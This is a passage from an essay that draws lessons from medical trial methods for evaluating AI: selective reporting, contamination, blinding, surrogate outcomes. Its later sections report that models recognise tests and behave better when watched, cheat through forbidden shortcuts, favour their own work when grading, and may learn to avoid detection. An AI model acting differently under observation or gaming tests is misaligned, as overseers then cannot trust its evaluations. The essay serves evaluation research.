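That does not yet show that the network predicts success in patients. In an earlier trial of 411 stroke patients, 39% of those given uric acid had an excellent recovery, compared with 33% of those given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the formula for two proportions, detecting a benefit of that size would take about 1,000 patients in each group, roughly five times as many as the trial had. The network may have chosen well, but its main achievement so far is rejecting most of its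 candidates before anyone paid for large human trials of them.

### What replication would cost for AI

An AI version could begin with several candidate systems and a shared protocol. Teams at perhaps five or six hospitals would each draw cases from their own records, use their own staff's wording and run every candidate with the harness its users would have. They would agree beforehand on the outcome, the graders and the cutoff score for dropping a candidate. Systems that did well on ordinary cases would go on to harder ones, such as poor-quality images or patients with several illnesses.

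Chen and colleagues found that about nine in ten medical benchmarks did not include even the simplest of these checks, which is testing whether a model's performance holds up when its inputs change.

Computing time would usually be a modest part of the cost. ARC Prize put the cost of GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard harness at $26,000. At that price, testing two models with two harnesses, three times each, would take 12 runs and cost $312,000. That is a lot for a university group but little for a company that spends billions on computing. Most question-and-answer benchmarks are far cheaper to run.

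The cost of expert judgement is harder to reduce. On OpenAI's GDPval, a professional took an estimated 109 minutes per task to check a model's work. If grading takes as long, grading 600 tasks for each of two systems would take about 2,180 hours, or $218,000 at $100 an hour. Dividing those tasks among five teams would add coordination costs but not require five times as many tasks.

Patient trials are by far the most expensive part of testing, because detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5% takes 21,600 patients, and cheaper computing does not reduce that number. It makes sense to reserve such trials for systems that have passed the cheaper tests and for decisions that affect many patients. A firm choosing software to draft its newsletters can accept much weaker evidence.

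Developers sometimes save money by running a small part of a benchmark and predicting the full score. König and colleagues cite recent work in which these predictions failed for the best-performing models. This method is therefore least reliable for the systems most likely to be described as better than humans.

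## Finding the results that were not reported

If a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will probably be too high, even if the test has a fair human comparator, realistic conditions and plenty of questions. Nobody could tell this from the test, because the developer kept the other nine scores private.

Medical researchers have names for several forms of this problem. Publication bias is the tendency to publish studies with good results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. Outcome switching is a change of measure within a single study, as when researchers planned to judge a drug by deaths but report hospital stays because those improved. In flexible analysis, researchers try several defensible ways of handling the data, such as different exclusions or subgroups, and report the one that gives a good result. People often do these things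 in good faith, since they can usually find a reason to prefer the analysis with the better result.

Suppose the charity that advises tenants makes a change that has no effect to its system, and measures ten outcomes, such as missed deadlines, rent arrears and evictions. Each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If the outcomes are unrelated, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. A report that mentioned only that outcome would make the change look like a success.

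### The missing stroke experiments

In *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010) estimated how many animal experiments on stroke treatments had gone unpublished, using data on 1,359 experiments with 16 treatments. Only ten publications, about 2% of the total, reported no significant effect on the amount of brain tissue that died. The experiments were so small that far more of them should have found no significant effect, even if every treatment worked.

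The team could not count unpublished experiments directly, so it looked for gaps among the published ones. Imprecise experiments should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If many of them show very large benefits and few show small benefits or harm, the unfavourable ones are probably missing. A method called trim-and-fill adds mirror images of the unmatched results until the scatter is symmetrical. It added 214 experiments, an increase of 16%, which lowered the average reduction in brain damage from 31.3% to 23.8%.

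The correction also changed which treatments looked best. Oestrogens appeared to reduce damage by 26.7% before the correction and 11.9% after it, while the clot-dissolving drug tPA went from 22.5% to 19.9%. According to a companion article by van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010), *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, about 500 treatments had helped animals, and tPA was one of only two that had worked in stroke patients. Sena and colleagues warn that the method is not robust enough to give a true effect for any single treatment, so the reversal is only suggestive.

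The overall figure is rough too. If every experiment counted equally, the 214 added ones would have to show that treatment made the damage about 24% worse on average. That seems harsh, so the method may have added results worse than the real ones. But the method found nothing missing for the failed drug NXY-059, although another review had tracked down four unpublished experiments on it, two of which showed no benefit. Sena and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The evidence that researchers left out disappointing experiments is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

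### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards, but none of the 30 earlier ones, had registered before publication with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers must state their main outcome. The share of trials that found a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) in the earlier group to 8% (2 of 25) in the later one.

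The obvious explanation is that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and could have reported a success if their investigators had been free to make that measure the main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show cause and effect, because the trials were few and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. Tougher comparators do not seem to be the reason, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

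Their list of trials suggests two more objections. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the register opened, so registration cannot have fixed their outcomes at the start, though it may have prevented a switch at the end. The earlier trials also more often measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. A rough count from the list shows how much this matters:

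| Main outcome | Trials showing benefit, before 2000 | Trials showing benefit, 2000 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Other measures, such as blood pressure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

The fall is just as steep among trials that counted deaths and similar events, so easier outcomes do not explain it. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall, but these data can't show how much. The 12 trials may be the more useful finding for someone reading an AI evaluation, because they show how often a study has an impressive result on something other than its main outcome.

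### The best of ten equally good variants

AI developers have many more results to choose from than drug companies do, because each result costs so little to produce. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 80%. On a test of 400 questions, each variant's measured score has a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 83%, three points too high.

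| Equally good variants tested | Average exaggeration in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

A rival that tested only one equally good model would appear three points behind on average. The exaggeration is smaller if the variants all answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, because their scores then differ less.

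In practice some variants are better than others, so it is sensible to choose the best. If the variants' true scores and the chance errors in measuring them each have a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will appear about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead will be luck. The developer can keep the real improvement and remove the luck by choosing the variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

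Tuning the harness has the same effect, because every change to the prompt, tools or time limit gives the score another chance to rise by luck. A developer who stops when the score looks good has in effect picked the best of many scores. The comparison is even less fair if the developer tunes the harness for its own model and runs a rival's model once with default settings. Tuning can also bring large real gains, as OpenAI's harness seems to have done on ARC-AGI-3. A tuned score is more trustworthy if the developer measured it on questions that were not used for tuning.

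Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance, and each developer could publish a table of only the benchmarks its own model won. A developer may leave out a benchmark for an innocent reason, such as that every model now gets nearly full marks on it. But there is reason to ask why when a developer leaves out a benchmark that featured in its earlier announcements, as OpenAI did with GDPval when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

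### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased model variants there without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the site.

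*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes submitting the same Cohere model to LMArena twice, under different names, to see how much scores vary by chance. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that this difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer who can submit many copies can publish only the one that scores highest by chance.

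The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with simulations. Their summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, but their main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that such numbers depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margins of error in the Cohere experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it was, or less with more votes. That is much closer to LMArena's estimate than to 100 points.

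Developers who submit several versions can benefit from real differences between them as well as from luck. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to find their best model this way, but the best model for winning votes may not be the best for other purposes. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer.

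LMArena denied that its policy was secret or favoured large companies, since it had published the policy in March 2024 and any developer could submit variants. It also said that the effect of luck quickly disappears as new votes arrive. How quickly depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If it adds new votes to them, an 11-point exaggeration after 3,000 votes will still be nearly seven points after 2,000 more. Discarding the votes from before release would remove the exaggeration immediately.

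Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and gives the results only to them. If a developer then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. The policy includes neither change, so readers cannot tell how many variants the developer of the top-ranked model tested privately. Willison adds that the unpublished scores would show how well a company is doing at building useful models.

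### Registering a test before running it

To preregister an AI test, evaluators would publicly state the model version, harness, questions, graders, main measure and rules for excluding data before they ran it. Animal researchers were slow to adopt this idea. *Threats to Validity in the Design and Conduct of Preclinical Efficacy Studies* (Henderson, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2013) found 26 sets of guidelines for animal studies. Twenty-three covered sample size, but only three asked researchers to state their hypotheses in advance, and four asked them to name primary and secondary outcomes. Sena and colleagues suggested a central register of animal experiments, which regulators could build into the existing approval system.

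Preregistration is easier to fake for AI benchmarks than for drug trials. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register the plan the next morning, whereas a drug company can't secretly run a four-year trial before registering it. Preregistration is therefore more convincing when someone other than the developer holds the questions, or when the test needs hundreds of human participants. A leaderboard could also serve as a register if it published every submission it received.

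Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results, whatever they are, before the researchers collect data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they already doubt, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Reviewing a plan takes months, and a developer may replace the model in that time. Registered reports are therefore better suited to questions that outlast one model, such as whether a training method makes models safer.

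Evaluators can also demand stronger statistical evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims instead of the usual 5%. In the example of the charity with ten outcomes, this would cut the chance of a lucky success from 22% to about 2.5%, but the trial would need about 70% more tenants to keep the same power. The stricter threshold would not protect against someone who tried hundreds of analyses.

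### What a checklist can do

Reporting checklists set out what researchers should say about their work, so that readers can spot omissions. STREAM is one for chemical and biological safety benchmarks, but it does not cover trials with people. For medical trials of AI, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist, such as which version of the algorithm the researchers used. A companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before a trial starts.

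Asking for a checklist may achieve little. Hair and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*, which asked some researchers submitting animal studies to include a completed ARRIVE checklist, the standard one for such research, and handled the other submissions as usual. No paper in either group complied fully. A single omission was enough to rule out full compliance, but even among the individual items, only the description of how the animals lived improved, from 52% of papers to 74%.

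A journal or customer might do better by insisting on a few important items and checking them. For AI, one of these could be the number of variants, harnesses and benchmarks the developer tried before choosing which result to publish. An outsider could check that number only with access to the developer's internal records.

### What outside assessors may publish

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outside organisations some of that access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that studied AI-written code. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms in detail. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research,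 set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
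| What the assessors may say about the limits | Whether they think a redaction is justified | The conditions and limits of their work |

METR has better terms on both access and publication, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Transluce has only six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that they do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

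Limits on access can hide results as effectively as limits on publication, because assessors cannot report on what they could not examine. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo will be unable to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo's right to discuss these limits in public may be one of the most valuable parts of its agreement, because without it readers could mistake an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

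METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outsider can find. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been literally true, but only someone with the private report could see what it left out.

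METR's own report then reached the public with redactions. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

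Byrne's proposal seems reasonable because a second body could check METR's reasoning without the details reaching Anthropic's competitors, much as drug regulators examine data that companies do not publish. AI companies now decide how much to show. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for their work.

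## Keeping developers, graders and models from knowing too much

A study that reports every result can still mislead if someone involved knew too much. A scientist who knows which rats received the new drug may score those rats generously, and a developer who has seen the test questions may train a model on them. Medical researchers' standard protections against this are random allocation, concealed allocation and blinding.

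### How the three safeguards work

Suppose a researcher tests a stroke drug on 20 rats. The researcher blocks an artery in each rat's brain, gives half the rats the drug, and later measures how much brain tissue has died.

In random allocation, researchers use a chance method, such as a computer's random numbers, to choose which rats get the drug. Taking whichever rat comes to hand isn't random, because the researcher may unconsciously pick the healthier ones. Even genetically identical rats need random allocation, because the operation blocks the artery more completely in some than in others. For this reason, van der Worp and colleagues recommend allocating the rats after the stroke, if possible.

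Allocation is concealed if the researcher enrolling the rats can't find out which treatment the next one will get. If a list on the wall shows that the next rat will get the drug, the researcher may judge a weak-looking rat unfit for the experiment. The drug group would then end up with stronger rats, even though the list is random.

Blinding keeps the people who care for the animals and measure the results from knowing which animals got the drug. It also matters when animals drop out. Suppose a cancer drug makes tumours grow, and the weakened animals die of lung infections. A researcher who excludes those deaths as unrelated to the drug will remove the animals with the largest tumours and hide the harm. Exclusions are safer if the researcher sets the rule in advance and has it applied by someone who doesn't know which animals got the drug.

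Animal studies in emergency medicine that did not report randomisation or blinding had more than three times the odds of a positive result. If half of the studies that reported these measures were positive, more than three-quarters of those that didn't would be. The evidence from stroke research is less consistent. An analysis of 13 meta-analyses, covering 15,635 animals, found no significant effect of randomisation or blinded scoring, and only a lack of concealed allocation was associated with larger effects.

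These comparisons rely on what researchers wrote, which was not always accurate. Some who reported "randomisation" had just picked animals from cages, which would make randomisation look less useful than it is. But careless studies may differ in other ways, such as treating the animals sooner after the stroke, and that could make randomisation look more useful than it is.

### The failure of NXY-059

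AstraZeneca's stroke drug NXY-059 had unusually extensive animal evidence. In 2008, Macleod and colleagues pooled experiments on 408 animals and found that the drug reduced dead brain tissue by about 43% on average. But few of the experiments reported random allocation or blinded scoring, and those few found much smaller benefits than the rest.

By then the drug had failed. In a first randomised trial of about 1,700 patients, those who received it had slightly less disability. A second trial, of about 3,300, found no benefit, and AstraZeneca stopped developing the drug.

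Weak safeguards probably don't explain the whole failure, because even the more careful experiments showed some benefit. The animals' normal blood pressure and the unpublished experiments may also have contributed. But before the company recruited 5,000 patients, anyone who had looked only at the more careful experiments would have expected much less from the drug.

Guidelines for animal research have recommended these safeguards for years. Of the 26 sets that Henderson and colleagues found, 20 called for random allocation, 20 for blinded scoring and 14 for concealed allocation. Practice has been slower to change, as two later reviews suggest. *Neuroprotective effects and mechanistic insights of sinomenine in ischemic stroke* covers a plant compound, and *Motor Rehabilitation Provides Modest Functional Benefits After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* covers exercise after a bleed in the brain. The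 older figures in the table come from van der Worp and colleagues.

| Animal studies reviewed | Reported random allocation | Reported blinded scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 183 of multiple sclerosis (2007) | 2% | 11% |
| 288 of stroke (2007) | 36% | 29% |
| 30 of rehabilitation after a brain bleed | 70% | 33% |
| 15 of sinomenine for stroke (2026) | 87% | 27% |

The reviews cover different treatments, so they can't establish a trend. Still, randomisation seems to have become much more common, or at least much more commonly reported, while blinded scoring has hardly changed. None of the 15 sinomenine studies described concealed allocation.

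### When developers have seen the questions

Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, including many benchmarks and discussions of their answers. A model trained on the answers can get a high score without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, and removing exact copies of the questions from the training data is not enough to prevent it, because a translated or reworded copy can also reveal the answer. Developers may also write practice questions that closely resemble a benchmark. Only some of what a model learns from these will be useful outside that test.

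A developer can check for leaked test questions by searching its training data for passages from the test, though outsiders usually can't do this and the search may miss reworded copies. Anyone can give a model the first half of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, the question was almost certainly in its training data. A model that fails this check may still have memorized the answer.

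Neither method shows how much the leak raised the score. Evaluators need new questions of the same kind and difficulty to measure this. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored almost as high as before.

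OpenAI ran a similar check on GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI then tried both models on 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August, too late to be in the training data. Astra again succeeded more often than Sol.

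This is good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at such attacks and hasn't just memorised more answers. It doesn't show that Astra would have scored 100% on ExploitBench without any leaked answers, since the new flaws all came from one program and may have been easier or harder than the old ones. With only 20 flaws, the measured success rates are also imprecise.

A model trained before either set of questions existed can help to separate leaks from difficulty. Suppose the results are as follows:

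| | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before the old questions came out | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Model trained after the old questions came out | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The older model can't have seen either set, so its drop suggests that the new questions are about five points harder. A leak could explain the remaining ten or so points of the newer model's drop. This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which is less likely to be true the more they differ in ability.

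The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates the probability that a biology experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so no model could have read the answers, but the test is very small.

Bio-Probe's questions are also hidden only from the model, not from OpenAI, which could test many variants of the model and keep the one that scores best. It is safer for an outside organisation to hold the questions, but it has to send them to the developer's model to run the test, so it needs an agreement that the developer will not keep them. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes, though evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample and retiring those questions from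 later tests.

### When graders know who did the work

A grader who knows that a chatbot wrote an answer may mark it more harshly or more generously than the same answer from a person. AI graders can have this bias too. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The label changed Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's scores by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and its effect on Sonnet 4.6 was between theirs and Haiku's.

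A bias of 0.2 points hardly matters if one system is two points better than another, but it could reverse the order of two systems that are 0.1 points apart. The test also measures only the effect of the label. A model might give higher scores to its own style of writing even when the label is removed. To check, evaluators could have people grade the same work and see whether the AI grader's scores exceed theirs by more for its own answers than for other answers.

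Testers can keep graders, human or AI, from knowing which work is the system's by hiding the source and mixing in work by people. Suppose the charity that advises tenants wants to know whether its system drafts good letters to landlords. It could take 100 of the system's letters and 100 by housing advisers, remove the names, put them all in the same template and shuffle them. Advisers who wrote none of the letters would then decide which ones they would send.

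If graders would send 60% of the system's letters, the result looks poor on its own, but quite good if they would send only 65% of the advisers' letters. For this reason, METR mixed accepted human code into its review of AI-written changes.

The charity should also ask the graders to guess who wrote each letter. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked, but if they are right 90% of the time, they recognised the system's style and removing the names achieved little. The charity could have someone rewrite all the letters in one style, but then the graders would be judging the rewriter's work as well. When style or layout is part of what makes the work good, evaluators can't hide it without changing what they are measuring.

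Blinding is harder still in a trial that gives some people an AI system and others none. Participants know which group they are in, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Surgery is also hard to blind, because the surgeon has to know which operation to perform. But as van der Worp and colleagues point out, researchers can almost always have the outcome scored by someone who doesn't know the group assignments. For the charity, that person could read the court's decision without knowing who helped the tenant.

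### When the model recognises the test

Van der Worp and colleagues see no need for double blinding in animal research because animals have no placebo effect, although the way a researcher handles an animal can affect its behaviour. When it comes to blinding, a language model is more like a patient than an animal, because it can read the test it is taking and its training data may include descriptions of similar tests. Researchers can blind a patient with a dummy pill that looks like the real one, but to blind a model they would need a test that looks just like ordinary use.

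Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often had it. Evaluators usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several such figures, including some from Apollo Research:

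| Test | Model | Share of runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests, same reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| The same tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

Awareness of being tested was higher in the newer model on both kinds of test, and much lower on tasks taken from real work. More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, but may be a sensible assumption when designing a test.

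Counting how often models mention testing can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention testing more often for some other reason. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, notes that such comments were about 30% more common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, mostly because of more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

Critics can also read too much into the counts. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* discounts GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour in one test with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, partly because the model thought about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI calls such thinking "metagaming", a broader category than evaluation awareness, and says that in this test it was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose. A model can suspect that a task is impossible without realising that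 the shortcut is a trap. The critic still has a point, because a model that thinks about its grader may be more careful than usual.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and argues that Anthropic measures awareness carefully but says little about its effects. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. That figure suggests that awareness often matters, but doesn't show whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

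The most direct evidence comes from changing only what a model believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which models worked on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Some runs began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
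| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and the extra line is the only difference between the runs. But the work took a couple of days, used one task for this comparison, and used the wording that seemed most likely to have an effect. The post calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model that someone is measuring its behaviour may also remind it to behave well, which is different from the model working out for itself that it is being tested.

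According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Anthropic also tried to reduce awareness by suppressing internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests. Stated awareness fell from 80% to between 0 and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%. This is consistent with the result for Fable 5.2, though suppressing the features could have affected the model's behaviour in other ways.

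Together these experiments are good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. How much this distorts a particular result depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, recognises the test in 41% of them, and never misbehaves when it does. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 59% of runs, so its rate in those runs is 1% / 0.59, or 1.7%. If it recognises the test in 95% of runs without saying so, the rate in the remaining runs is 20%. These figures represent the model's true rate only if it would have misbehaved equally often in both kinds of run had it not recognised the test. If it mostly recognises the runs with the strongest temptations, the true rate is higher.

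Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may be careless in what it believes is a toy environment with nothing real at stake. But it could be just as careless in a real environment that it mistakes for a simulated one. OpenAI's system card mentions real security incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated.

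Better results from a newer model are therefore ambiguous. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, and that a traditional pre-release test isn't enough.

### Building tests from real use

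The most promising remedy is to make tests from real work. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last step and had a new model write that step. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, so the new model could not damage anything real.

To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and the replay and asked which was real. Sol picked GPT-6 Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The replays did well on this check, which is the same as asking graders to guess who wrote a letter. However, Astra was the model taking the test, and it mentions being tested more than three times as often as Sol does on these tasks, so it may notice clues that Sol misses.

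Stated awareness of being tested was 0.76% in the original conversations and 9.6% in Astra's replays. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative because the original conversations came from a mixture of models. I think the 9.6% deserves more weight than OpenAI gives it, since it at least comes from Astra. We still need to know how often Astra mentions being tested when it does the same kind of work for real.

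Astra's replays produced 34 serious warnings of misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't mention might.

Replays also go out of date as people find new uses for a model, and a company needs the right to use the conversations. A bigger limitation is that serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary work. At Astra's rate, most samples of 500 tasks would contain no serious warning. Evaluators who want to see how a model responds to an unusual temptation usually have to construct the situation themselves, which makes it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

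## Checking whether the score stands in for the outcome that matters

Even an accurate and unbiased score is useful only if it tracks something people care about. Almost all AI tests measure a surrogate for the real outcome, such as a benchmark score, a doctor's rating of a treatment plan, or the number of hours a system saves. Drug trials use surrogates too, because it can take years to find out whether a treatment helps people live longer. Some of those surrogates have been badly misleading.

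### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea in the late 1980s. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Every patient who was randomized had therefore already responded to the drug as measured by the surrogate, the number of extra beats.

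These are the deaths among patients assigned to two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, or to their placebos, over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped both drugs. Watching for milder problems would not have revealed the danger, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about as common with the drugs as with placebo. The extra beats may have been mostly a sign of damaged heart muscle, in which case removing them would not have treated the damage. The drugs also caused harm that the investigators could not explain.

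*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later applied this result too widely, including to patients with quite different heart conditions. CAST showed that one surrogate failed for particular drugs in people who had had a heart attack, so it also doesn't show that surrogates in general are useless.

An AI system can improve a sign of good work without improving the work itself. For example, housing advisers who write thorough case notes may also tend to give good advice. But if careless advisers use AI to write thorough notes, their advice does not improve.

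### How researchers validate a surrogate

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, summarise it as three conditions:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The surrogate affects the outcome.
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

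We can write the last condition as:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

A surrogate fully stands in for the outcome if, once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had does not change our estimate of the outcome. The CAST drugs failed this condition, because patients who took them had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often than patients on placebo.

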